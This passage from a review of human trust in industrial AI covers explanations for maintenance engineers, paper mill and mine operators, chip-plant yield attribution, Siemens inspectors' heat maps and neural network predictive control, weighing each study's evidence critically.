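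Several studies also found that staff want to keep control of the decision. The Dutch research project PrimaVera discussed ten propositions about behaviour with six experts from industry and universities. It concluded that people accept a model more readily if they trust it or its maker, have control over the decision, have enough mental capacity to deal with it, and work in an organisation that assigns such decisions sensibly. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a system in which engineers make the final decision on each recommendation. They can correct a bad recommendation, and the system uses the corrections to adjust its models. It uses decision trees, partly because engineers can interpret them.

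These studies explain why people reject a maintenance model. None of them followed individual overrides to find out whether the machine later failed, so they don't show how often people were right to reject the model.

### Do explanations improve maintenance decisions?

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested this with 24 chemical engineering students. In each of 48 cases, the students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. A decision aid also gave an answer, which was wrong in eight cases.

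Each student used four versions of the display: one with no explanation, one with feature importance for the top five measurements, one with if-then rules (such as a limit that a reading had crossed), and one with both feature importance and rules. The aid made mistakes because it used the wrong measurements or weighted measurements incorrectly, so the explanations should have helped students notice the mistakes.

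The explanations made no significant difference to the students' accuracy, trust, workload or speed, or to how often they correctly accepted or rejected the aid's answer. The result for feature importance is less clear, because the odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high with it as without any explanation (p = 0.06). The if-then rules had almost no effect. Each student saw only two wrong answers per display, which gave 48 chances to catch a mistake in each condition, too few to detect a modest benefit.

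The training may also have hidden some of the benefit of explanations. The researchers taught students to work out the correct state from the readings and a table of probabilities, and every version of the display included that table, so the students probably had less need of an explanation. A maintenance engineer with 59 alarms and no such table might find explanations more useful.

Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, reports a more favourable result from three experienced press-line operators in car manufacturing. They dealt with four faults on a simulated control panel, once with only warnings and error codes and once with causes, confidence cues and recommended actions added. With only warnings and error codes, the operators sometimes trusted the system and sometimes hesitated to follow it. The added information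 made their trust steadier. They were sceptical of warnings that did not fit the line's normal routine, and even a seemingly correct warning could annoy them if it interrupted their work.

This is weak evidence that explanations help. Apak describes the differences without giving the measurements, and three people are too few for a statistical test. The fuller display also showed operators what to do, which might have helped them even without any reasons. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) provides stronger evidence from a different task. It found that workers inspecting finished products at a Siemens factory did better with explanations.

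### When a prevented failure leaves no proof

Suppose engineers repair all 59 flagged pumps and none of them fails. The month's records then show 59 alarms without a failure and one failure without an alarm. Those records alone would suggest that the model was wrong every time, although the repairs it prompted prevented nine failures.

The benefit appears only in the total number of failures. If the engineers had repaired 59 pumps at random, about nine of the others would still have failed, instead of one. A company with 1,000 pumps would notice the difference within a month or two, but a plant with five would not. If each pump has the same 1 percent risk of failing in a month, the smaller plant has a 55 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure even if it has no model. That chance falls to 5 percent only after five years, so a clean record over a shorter period is weak evidence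 that the model works. *Predictive Maintenance*, a University of Gothenburg study of nine people in maintenance and related roles, lists uncertain return on investment among the barriers to adoption, which makes sense if a plant can't count the failures it avoided.

Engineers can partly check a failure warning by examining the parts they remove. A cracked bearing shows that the warning had a real cause, but it doesn't show that the pump would have failed that month, because the bearing might have lasted another year.

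A better test is to record the model's warnings for several months without acting on them. This is reasonable for a cheap pump with a standby, but not for a pipe full of flammable liquid. The parallel running that Golightly and colleagues describe is a safer compromise, but its results are less clear because existing maintenance prevents some of the failures the model predicts.

Corrosion models largely avoid the problem, since an engineer can measure the thickness of a pipe's wall without waiting for a leak. But if engineers measure only the pipes that the model estimates to be thin, they will find its wasteful errors and miss the dangerous ones, where the wall is thinner than the estimate. They also need to measure some pipes that the model classes as sound. Periodic inspections do this for Yokogawa's model, and patrols do it for the places that Mitsubishi Chemical's classifier grades C.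 Companies that cut these checks to save money also lose evidence about whether the model is safe.

The missing proof also makes it harder to train the next model. Löwenmark and colleagues had almost no reliable records of how faults had developed, so they used analysts' notes and maintenance work orders instead. A work order records what someone believed about a machine, and a model trained on it can learn that person's mistakes. The notes are also imprecise, because each describes a whole component, which may have several measuring points. If a fault is visible at one point out of four, a model that judges every point correctly would match the note only 25 percent of the time.

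## AI advice for operators in paper mills and a copper mine

Maintenance engineers usually have days to consider a warning, but a control room operator may have to decide within minutes whether to change a setting, and then wait hours to see the result. From 2022 to 2025, a European project called EXPLAIN designed AI forecasts and explanations for such operators, among others. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, lists 15 partners and eight uses, including work by ABB with the Swedish mining company Boliden. Operators in the project's studies liked comparing the present with similar past situations, but many misread rankings of the model's inputs. The studies provide much better evidence of what operators wanted than of whether explanations improved their decisions.

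### Forecasts for a digester and a flotation plant

In a pulp mill's digester, heat and chemicals dissolve the lignin that holds wood fibres together. The Kappa number measures how much lignin remains. At the mill in the EXPLAIN studies, operators aim for a Kappa number of about 30, and their adjustments typically take hours to have an effect. In copper flotation, operators add chemicals that make copper minerals stick to air bubbles, which carry the minerals to the surface of a tank of ground ore and water.

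Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested process forecasts with eight flotation operators from Boliden and six digester operators from the forestry company Södra. For each process, the developers trained a temporal fusion transformer, a neural network that forecasts measurements over time, on the plant's records. A dashboard showed the forecast, the precision of past forecasts, the importance of each input and the readings from every sensor in the model. For safety reasons, the operators tried the dashboard in a separate room, and it had no control over the plant.

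### Two ways to explain a forecast

A temporal fusion transformer produces a feature importance ranking as part of its forecast. It calculates a score $z_i$ for each input and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network then combines the inputs in proportion to these weights. Every weight is positive, so the ranking doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast.

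Other methods, such as SHAP, give each input a contribution with a plus or minus sign. Suppose a mill forecasts Kappa with this made-up formula, which is far simpler than a neural network:

$$K=30+0.5\,(K_0-30)-0.02\,(H-1000)-(A-20)+0.1\,(M-45)$$

Here $K_0$ is the latest measured Kappa, $H$ is the H-factor (which combines cooking time and temperature), $A$ is the alkali dose as a percentage of the wood's weight, and $M$ is the moisture of the wood chips in percent. For a formula like this, an input's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its current and usual values.

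| Input | Now | Usual | Contribution to Kappa | Importance | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest Kappa | 34 | 30 | +2.0 | 40% | 33 |
| H-factor | 925 | 1,000 | +1.5 | 30% | 1,050 |
| Alkali dose | 19 | 20 | +1.0 | 20% | 19.5 |
| Chip moisture | 50 | 45 | +0.5 | 10% | 48 |
| Forecast Kappa | 35 | 30 | +5.0 | | 31.3 |

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to differ for the model to give another result. If the operator wants a Kappa between 27 and 32, the usual method looks for the smallest change that would bring the forecast into that range:

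$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad 27\le f(x')\le 32$$

Here $x$ is the current inputs, $x'$ is the changed inputs, $f$ is the model and $d$ measures the size of the change. In the example, raising either the H-factor from 925 to 1,075 or the alkali dose from 19 to 22 percent would bring the forecast down to 32. If the H-factor normally varies by about 50 and the alkali dose by about 0.5, the H-factor needs the smaller change relative to its normal variation.

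Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, used a simpler method. Their program searched the mill's records for periods with a Kappa between 27 and 32, and showed the five that most resembled the present one. The last column of the table gives an invented example. The values in a past case really occurred together, but many of them may differ from the present ones. If the operator copied only the example's H-factor of 1,050, the formula would forecast a Kappa of 32.5, which is still too high.

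### Why neither explanation proves cause and effect

Both methods describe the model, which may be wrong about the plant. As with reflux on the methanol column, operators' adjustments can lead a model to learn an effect in reverse. Suppose operators cook hard wood for longer, but it still comes out with more lignin than soft wood. A model fitted to records that omit wood type could learn that more cooking raises Kappa. Feature importance would correctly rank the H-factor as important to this model, but an operator who followed a counterfactual for lowering Kappa would cook less, which would raise it further.

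Past cases have a similar weakness. Kappa may have stayed on target in the earlier period because the wood was softer, not because of the H-factor the operator is about to copy. To find out what a change will do, engineers need to understand the chemistry or run a test in which they change one setting and hold the others steady.

### How operators read the rankings

Zhang and colleagues found that most operators did not understand the importance ranking at first glance, although it helped them choose which sensors to look at first. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important input was a cause, because they normally think about the process in terms of causes. Some were confused that the latest Kappa value was important for forecasting Kappa. It helps the forecast because a slow process tends to stay near its latest value, but operators cannot adjust that value. The flotation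 model also used the day of the month, which meant nothing to the operators. Some participants understood the ranking but disagreed about which inputs should matter most.

Most participants also thought the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the results, and a few believed it could change the flotation chemicals or the H-factor. This mistake is understandable in a plant full of automatic controls, but it is dangerous because an operator might wait for the model to make a correction that it will not make.

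Some operators also misread the display of past precision, mistaking its ranges for the limits within which Kappa or copper recovery should stay. Even after the researchers explained the display, participants generally did not use it to judge the forecast.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators trust a model more when its explanation shows the variables they consider essential, even if the model relies on others. This may be true, but it would be a bad way to design an explanation, because it would reassure operators even when the model is relying on something irrelevant.

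Operators at a German power plant liked feature importance more. According to the EXPLAIN Project, they rated it the most helpful part of an anomaly-detection dashboard because it would help them direct a colleague to the fault. A ranking of sensors is well suited to locating a problem, but it doesn't show what to change, which is what the digester operators needed to know.

### Past cases and what-if questions

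*Explainable AI for the Process Industry*, a designer's portfolio page on Contra about work for ABB, lists five kinds of explanation that users wanted: why, how, impact, certainty and what if. The designer had not found "impact" in earlier research. Feature importance mainly addresses the "why". An operator deciding whether to raise the H-factor also needs to know how the change would affect the rest of the process, how certain the forecast is, and what a different setting would do.

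The idea of using past cases as explanations came from watching operators work. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators during their shifts at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a measurement drifted, operators plotted up to the last eight hours of related variables and looked for an obvious cause. If they didn't find one, they searched weeks, months or a year back for a similar situation and checked what had worked then.

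In February 2024, five operators from one plant tried the resulting prototype, which showed similar past cases alongside feature importance. Four said the combination best helped them understand the forecasts. Three chose the past cases when asked which explanation helped them decide what to adjust, and one chose both. Nearly all used the panel for comparing past and present readings extensively, but they wanted more context, such as dates, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and any outside events that affected the process.

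The prototype had some sensor names wrong. The researchers discovered the errors too late to fix them, so they told the operators to treat the prototype as a mock-up. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that operators liked the format, but it could not show whether they would choose the right adjustment.

In another study at a pulp mill, operators asked for a way to test their own ideas. Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, wanted to design ways for operators to give feedback that would improve a Kappa model. They interviewed five operators, held workshops with six and tested the result with three others. Workshop participants doubted that they would keep rating forecasts for long, and one said, "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI."

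They preferred a graph into which they could drag a planned change, such as a higher H-factor, or outside information, such as wetter wood. The model would then recalculate the forecast. Operators would benefit immediately, and the developers would get a record of information that the sensors had missed. The three evaluators were generally positive, and one said that today "we guess a lot".

Such a graph would be useful, but it could also make a wrong model more persuasive. If the model has wrongly learned that more cooking raises Kappa, the graph will show Kappa rising whenever the operator drags the H-factor higher. Operators would need to compare the graph's predictions with what happens after real adjustments. One workshop participant liked being able to see afterwards whether a prediction had been correct, a feature that would make this comparison easier.

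The design also lets operators choose among several models, on the assumption that they will gradually abandon the inaccurate ones. That would work only if they could see how accurate each model has been. Otherwise, they might choose the model whose advice matches what they already think.

### What does 42 percent confidence mean?

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) studied how to show operators that a forecast is uncertain. They interviewed six operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill and observed another at Södra Cell, Södra's pulp business. They then built an interactive prototype that forecasts the brightness of bleached pulp and tested it with four operators at Braviken.

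The prototype showed a forecast with a blurred band around it, a confidence of 42 percent, the inputs behind the forecast, and a panel for trying other settings. A second screen compared past forecasts with actual results. Most participants read the 42 percent as the probability that the forecast would match the outcome. One thought that even 42 percent was more reliable than the mill's current manual method.

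But brightness is a continuous measurement, so a forecast almost never matches it exactly. The percentage means something only if the operator knows how close counts as a match. If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 brightness points, the chance of being within 1 point is about 42 percent, and within 3 points about 90 percent. The same forecast could appear unreliable or very reliable. A display such as "90 percent chance of being between 67 and 73" would avoid the problem. One participant said that the number meant little without context, and participants also wanted to know whether the forecast was within an acceptable range of the target.

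The comparison with past results was among the features operators valued most. In the earlier interviews, one operator warned that it could create "a false sense of security", because conditions in the mill keep changing. This is a good objection, since a model that was right all summer may fail on frozen wood in January. The thesis recommends showing the conditions under which each past forecast was made, so operators can judge whether the record applies to current conditions.

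One participant worried more about the data than the model. The mill rarely calibrated its sensors, so he expected to find it hard to trust any system that used their readings. An explanation of the model would not reveal a badly calibrated sensor unless the operator already knew what the reading should be.

On a questionnaire scored from −2 to +2, the four participants gave the display an average of 0.9 for usefulness, 1.0 for satisfaction, and 0.67 for comprehensibility and trustworthiness. One of the four was negative throughout, and the authors treat these scores only as indications.

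### From stated preferences to behaviour

The EXPLAIN researchers came closest to testing operators' understanding when they covered the forecast with a sheet of paper and asked the same digester and flotation operators to predict it from the explanations. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only two of seven digester operators and two of six flotation operators used the explanations as intended, although it lists six digester and eight flotation participants. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on. All eight flotation operators had trouble finding the information they needed, and the dashboard left out sensors they usually check.

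The result suggests that most of the operators ignored the explanations, but the test had a flaw. Operators predict where the process is heading as part of their job, so an experienced operator can match a correct forecast without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that future tests balance correct and incorrect forecasts. This would also show whether explanations help operators catch the model's mistakes, which matters more than whether they can imitate the model.

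Experiments outside the control room have measured more of the effects of explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* found that explanations improved inspection results in a factory. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations of a model that estimates house prices. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, as shown by their behaviour, while counterfactuals that gave a single value did not. For the Kappa example, this suggests showing a range of suitable H-factors instead of the single value 1,075. However, the participants were not running a plant, and greater trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

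Evidence from daily use is even rarer. Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Process Control*, studied an AI service that recommends chemical doses at the wastewater plant of a Finnish cardboard factory. After a few months of use, they interviewed the plant's only two main operators and a production engineer. The operators treated the service as one source of information and compared its recommendations with their own knowledge.

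The operators had specific reasons for not trusting the service fully. The instruments got dirty, the weather affected the outdoor pools, and the plant took time to respond to a dose. The service also relied on the factory running in one normal way, so its information became unreliable during planned changes such as maintenance. The operators had also learned that a software update could leave it with wrong network addresses and distort its values. Their trust was therefore fairly well calibrated, at least in that they knew several conditions in which the service was likely to fail. They had learned about these conditions by working with the service and talking to colleagues, and they said their trust had grown over time.

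Operators could accept a recommendation, or reject it and add a short reason, but they weren't sure who read the reasons or what happened to them. A rejection with the note "maintenance on the board machine" could show developers where the service fails, if someone checks what happened after the rejection.

The operator whom Ljungberg and Kjellberg observed at Södra Cell said the plant had removed an earlier prediction system because its forecasts were inaccurate and the staff couldn't trust it. This is a single recollection, but it suggests that better explanations are unlikely to keep a model in use if its forecasts have been poor.

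### What engineers and operators need

In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at the German plastics company REHAU about a planned assistant for machine settings, and compared the needs of people in different jobs. One use would be to control the pressure at which a machine forces melted plastic into shape, which depends on eight adjustable settings. The researchers proposed a model made of if-then rules, which is not a neural network.

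According to the interviewees, operators want explanations only when they ask for them, in two or three sentences without formulas or graphs. They care only about the few rules that apply at the moment. Process engineers want to inspect the whole model, which for this task should have no more than 15 to 20 rules. They would study the decisions that went wrong and look for ways to improve the process itself. Data scientists would accept a less transparent model if it performed substantially better and passed rigorous statistical tests.

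These differences fit the contrast that Kotriwala and colleagues drew between the two jobs, but they interviewed no current operators. They held a pilot interview with a director and his staff, then interviewed four people, two of them former operators. People can be wrong about what their colleagues need. The director thought that only data scientists might want to analyse the whole model, but the process engineer wanted to as well. The claim that operators have no use for graphs also doesn't fit the Swedish mills, where operators plot trends all the time. The work may differ, but it would be safer to ask the operators at REHAU.

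In *Process industry disrupted*, Vegter, Blok and Wesselink (2025) observed the development of AI at two manufacturing plants. They found that engineers treated the plant as a technical system they could keep altering, while operators had what they call a "symbiotic relationship" with the production process. An engineer might therefore see a new forecast as one more improvement, while an operator might find that it changes how they perceive and run a process they know closely.

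The researchers also warn that data tools could give engineers more power over operators by letting engineers "re-script" operators' work. For example, engineers who choose a model's inputs and target also influence what operators pay attention to. Vegter and colleagues argue that companies should look for faults in how they develop such tools, not just in how workers use them. The flotation dashboard supports their argument, since training the operators would not have supplied the sensors its designers left out.

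## AI explanations for engineers and inspectors in electronics factories

Electronics factories test their chips and circuit boards, so researchers can count how often people decide correctly with and without an explanation, whereas in a paper mill they can seldom tell which adjustment would have been right. At a Swiss chip plant, feature attributions (each input's contribution to a model's prediction, calculated by methods such as SHAP) helped engineers find better machines. At a Siemens factory, heat maps made inspectors more accurate. But in a laboratory experiment, highlights in the wrong place made people miss faults they would otherwise have found.

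### What chip engineers asked for at Infineon

Chip makers call their soft sensors virtual metrology. Such a model might estimate a film's thickness from the readings of the machine that deposited it, which saves a physical measurement. In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) report interviews of about 15 minutes each with four engineers at Infineon, the chip maker where Mević works. Two were process engineers, who keep production running reliably, and two were development engineers, who work on new processes. AI had little part in their daily work, so they mostly described what they would want from it.

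The process engineers wanted to know what was currently wrong and where to look. They also wanted to see whether the inputs were within limits, and whether the system had detected maintenance, a changed recipe or a new product. The development engineers wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm, a confidence score, a warning when the model had too little data, and a way to ask what would happen if they changed a setting.

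Standard methods such as SHAP provide little of this. Suppose a model predicts that a film will be too thick, and SHAP attributes most of the excess to chamber pressure. A process engineer still doesn't know whether the pressure gauge is faulty, a pump is worn or someone serviced the chamber that morning. A development engineer still doesn't know how certain the prediction is or what lowering the pressure would do. Other methods can help show the effect of changing an input. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses curves that show how a prediction changes as one input varies, and gives staff a recommended range for each selected input.

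Mević and Krivić point out that none of the four interviewees asked for attribution scores. This is weak evidence that such scores are useless, because the interview questions were general and people rarely ask for a technique they haven't seen. There were only two interviewees in each job, so the differences between the jobs could also be differences between individuals.

The engineers did not expect explanations alone to earn their trust. They wanted to run the AI alongside the existing procedures and compare the results, and one suggested that several years of correct predictions would be convincing. They also wanted management to decide who would be responsible for the AI's mistakes before anyone relied on it.

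### From attributions to a choice of machines

Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, used attributions to decide what to change in a factory. They worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids in Lenzburg, Switzerland, which makes transistor chips on silicon wafers. Each batch goes through 200 process steps before the company tests the chips to find the yield, the share that pass. To keep the actual figures secret, the company rescaled yield so that its worst past batch scored 0 and its best scored 100. The average on this scale was 82.1.

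The researchers had records of 1,197 batches, each described by 3,614 measurements. They fitted gradient-boosted decision trees, which are not a neural network, to 957 batches and kept the other 240 for testing. The predictions missed the actual yield by 6.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 for always guessing the average yield.

They then used SHAP to calculate each measurement's contribution to each prediction. To find out which process steps mattered most, they calculated an importance for each step $k$:

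$$\Theta_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\varphi_j^{(i)}\right|$$

Here $\varphi_j^{(i)}$ is the contribution of measurement $j$ to the prediction for batch $i$, $M$ is the number of batches, and $P_k$ is the set of measurements from step $k$. The formula ignores the sign of each contribution, so a measurement that raises yield in some batches and lowers it in others still counts as important. Step 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, ranked first with 4.18, followed by step 166, an etching step, with 2.30.

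The engineers could not act on the ranking alone, because they could not directly set the measurements in these two steps. They suggested that the readings might depend on which machine did the work. The researchers then added up the contributions from each step, this time keeping the signs, and averaged them for each machine. In the implantation step, the three machines averaged −13.4, −11.4 and +2.4 points. In the etching step, the averages for the four machines ranged from −13.5 to +1.6 points. The proposed change was to send this product through the best machine at each step and use the others for less sensitive work.

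### Testing the choice on the production line

Hitachi ABB tested both changes on a new batch of 24 wafers. It divided the batch into four groups of six and treated them identically except at the two steps.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Scaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated | Lowest-rated | 38.2 |
| Highest-rated | Lowest-rated | 50.6 |
| Lowest-rated | Highest-rated | 85.7 |
| Highest-rated | Highest-rated | 86.0 |

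Changing the etching machine raised the yield by 47.5 points with the poor implantation machine and by 35.4 with the good one. Changing the implantation machine added 12.4 points with the poor etching machine but only 0.3 with the good one. Etching, which the attributions ranked second, therefore affected yield far more than implantation in the trial.

Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the poor implantation machines more often, which increased that step's importance across all past batches, and that the two gains don't simply add up, because a damaged chip can't be restored. These points explain the ranking and the small combined gain well, but not why the average contributions implied a gain of 15 to 16 points from either change, when the actual gains in the trial were 47.5 points for one and 12.4 for the other. At least for this batch, the attributions helped identify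 useful changes but were poor estimates of their size.

The company calculated that the two changes together reduced yield loss by 21.7 percent. That figure compares the best group with the average of past production, not with the trial's control group. It is weaker evidence than the table because about half of all past batches had a scaled yield above 85.5. The 47.8-point gap between the best group and the control group is much harder to attribute to chance, but it compares the best machines with the worst, so ordinary production would gain less.

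Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another chip, whose low yield nobody had been able to explain. The model identified two etching steps that the company's usual tools had missed, and the engineers made a change at each. Yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3 percent lower than from February to June. This comparison covers far more chips than the trial, but anything else that changed that summer could have contributed to the drop.

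### Why a trial is better evidence of cause

As at the pulp mill, an attribution describes only the model. The records behind it mix the effect of a machine with differences between the batches it received. Let $Y_A$ be the yield a batch would have on machine A, and $Y_B$ its yield on machine B. The difference in the records is

$$E[Y_A\mid A]-E[Y_B\mid B]=\underbrace{E[Y_A-Y_B\mid A]}_{\text{effect of the machine}}+\underbrace{E[Y_B\mid A]-E[Y_B\mid B]}_{\text{difference between batches}}$$

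where "$\mid A$" means the average over batches that went to machine A. Suppose supervisors send difficult batches to machine B. These would yield 75 on either machine, and the others would yield 85 on either. The records show a 10-point advantage for machine A, although the machines are equally good. If no measurement identifies the difficult batches, a model will probably blame machine B, and its attributions will faithfully report that mistake. Held-back batches would contain the same pattern, so they couldn't expose the mistake.

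In the trial, all four groups came from one batch and went through the same machines at the other 198 steps. The difference between batches was therefore close to zero, and the remaining difference came mostly from the machines.

The company's experts later proposed that the poorly performing implantation machines tended to contaminate wafers with particles, and that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched wafers at four positions. Engineers can look for particles and scratches, so these explanations are easier to check than an attribution.

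Engineers cannot tell from a trial on one batch how long the advantage will last, because machines wear and staff repair them. They also cannot use past records to identify a cause that never varied. If an oven has always been too hot, they have to vary the temperature deliberately to learn what a lower one would do.

The study also doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group of engineers tried to choose machines without them. The researchers did compare their method with other models. A linear model gave the etching step no weight, and a single decision tree found no harm from the worst etching machine. They don't report a simple ranking of machines by average yield, which might also have found the problem.

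According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), engineers at another chip maker wanted a decision tree because they were comfortable interpreting one. The developers used an accurate neural network to improve a small tree, whose top factors included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer then controlled some of these factors more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3 percent. Without a control group, it is hard to say how much of that rise the tighter control caused.

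### Heat maps for inspectors at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* measured how explanations affected individual decisions. In 2021, staff at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, or about ten seconds a board. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective. Of the 56 participants, the analysis excludes six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience.

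All the inspectors saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, with a score below 90 suggesting a defect. The researchers randomly chose some inspectors to also see a heat map, which marked where the board being inspected seemed to differ from a faultless one. The published percentages imply that 26 people had heat maps and 22 did not.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
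|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Incorrect predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved everything would score 50 percent, even though 86 percent of the boards were good. The heat maps raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0, and did not slow them down.

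Inspectors who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done by itself. On average, they overruled about 13 of its 195 correct predictions, while inspectors with heat maps overruled about 3. Inspectors with only the score also accepted an average of 0.7 of the AI's five wrong predictions, compared with 0.2 for those with heat maps. Most of the errors that the heat maps prevented were therefore cases of inspectors overruling the AI when it was right.

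This is good evidence that heat maps stop experienced inspectors from rejecting correct predictions. The evidence that the maps help people catch the AI's mistakes is weaker, because everyone saw the same five mistakes, and a different five might have been harder to spot.

It is also unclear whether the heat maps worked as explanations. An inspector who sees only a score of 60 has to search the whole board, while a heat map shows where to look. A plain circle around the suspected defect might have helped just as much, but no group saw one. The researchers also gave the task to people recruited online who had no inspection experience, and heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. If the main benefit came from comparing the AI's reasons with expert knowledge, one would expect a larger difference between this gain and the inspectors' gain.

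The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the bare score helped or harmed. Defects were also more common than on a normal production line. An inspector who sees one bad board in a thousand may check the heat map less carefully by the end of a shift.

A parallel experiment with 113 radiologists had a less favourable result when the AI was wrong. Heat maps on chest X-rays raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, and radiologists who saw them followed more of the correct predictions. But they overruled only 50.8 percent of the incorrect ones, compared with 57.7 percent among radiologists who saw only a score. Heat maps can therefore improve average accuracy while making people somewhat more likely to accept an AI's errors.

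### Highlights in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) studied such errors directly. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university's volunteer pool had five seconds per picture to look for a faulty bar among the 81 in a chocolate mould. They first saw a simulated AI's verdict on whether the mould was faulty, and in half of the main trials a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so they could put some around a good bar while the real fault was elsewhere.

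In the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see, a correctly placed box cut errors from 32.7 to 1.9 percent, while a misplaced box raised them from 29.3 to 54.1 percent. When the box was misplaced, the AI was still right that the mould was faulty, but many people looked at the box, saw a good bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this explanation, since participants looked at the real fault in 53.6 percent of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9 percent without a box.

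Boxes still reduced errors overall, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because most were in the right place. A correct box prevented 30.8 errors per 100 faulty moulds, and a misplaced one caused 24.8. If $q$ is the share of boxes on real faults that are correctly placed, boxes reduce missed faults when

$$30.8\,q>24.8\,(1-q),\quad\text{or}\quad q>0.45$$

This threshold assumes that people react to a misplaced box the same way however rare such boxes are. They would probably check less carefully if 99 percent of the boxes were in the right place, so each misplaced one might do more harm.

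These results don't contradict the Siemens experiment, whose reported results don't separate out cases with misplaced heat maps. The Siemens inspectors also had long experience, a faultless board for comparison and more time than the students, who had a five-second limit. They might recover from a misleading heat map more often than the students, but neither experiment shows whether they would.

An accurate model can still have heat maps that mark the wrong area. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examined several neural networks that classify defects on wafers. One was accurate about 95 to 96 percent of the time, but a common method drew nearly the same heat map for it whatever the wafer looked like. An inspector who followed that map would usually search the wrong area. A factory therefore needs to test the heat maps as well as the predictions,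 for example by checking whether the marked area moves when the defect does.

Asking inspectors whether they find the heat maps helpful would not be an adequate test. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examined how a language model's explanations affect people's understanding of and trust in such displays, including a heat map of a circuit board. It measured how well its 128 participants felt they understood, which is useful for improving the wording. But Müller and colleagues' participants could have understood what the red box meant and still missed the fault.

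## Neural network predictive control and the direction of its responses

A neural network inside model predictive control (MPC) adjusts the process itself, often every minute, so engineers have to settle most of their doubts before they switch it on, whereas inspectors can overrule a model one circuit board at a time. Engineers have worried most about the direction of the network's responses. A network can closely match years of plant records and still get the sign of a gain wrong, which makes the controller drive the process away from its target.

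### Why polymer plants wanted neural networks

For an output $y$ and an input $u$, the gain is the derivative

$$g=\frac{\partial y}{\partial u}$$

taken after the plant has settled. Ordinary MPC uses a linear model, in which every gain is a constant. That is good enough for a plant that stays near one operating point, but a polymer reactor may switch between grades of plastic every few days. On one polyethylene reactor, some gains varied by a factor of ten or more, according to Piche, Keeler and colleagues, in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*. They worked for Pavilion Technologies, a company in Austin, Texas, that sold MPC software containing a neural network.

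Neural network software was a small part of the predictive control market. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, collected figures from suppliers in mid-1999 and counted 4,542 linear applications and 93 nonlinear ones. Of the 93, Pavilion had 43 and Aspen Technology had 6, and both companies' products used neural networks. Pavilion's largest group was polymer plants, with 15 applications, followed by refineries with 13. Only 17 of the linear applications were listed under polymers. These figures are approximate because the suppliers decided for themselves what to count as an application.

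Pavilion's controller combined two models. A neural network trained on plant history predicted where the outputs would settle, and a linear model, usually fitted to a test on the plant, predicted how they would get there. When operators asked for a new grade, the software calculated the network's gain at the present operating point, $g_i$, and at the planned one, $g_f$, and drew a straight line between them:

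$$g(u)=g_i+(g_f-g_i)\,\frac{u-u_i}{u_f-u_i}$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_f$ are the input's present and final values. If the gain is 2 at $u_i$ and 8 at $u_f$, the controller uses a gain of 5 halfway between them. Engineers could set limits on both gains, and so choose how far the controller departed from the linear controllers they were used to. Piche and colleagues say this choice was important for acceptance in many applications.

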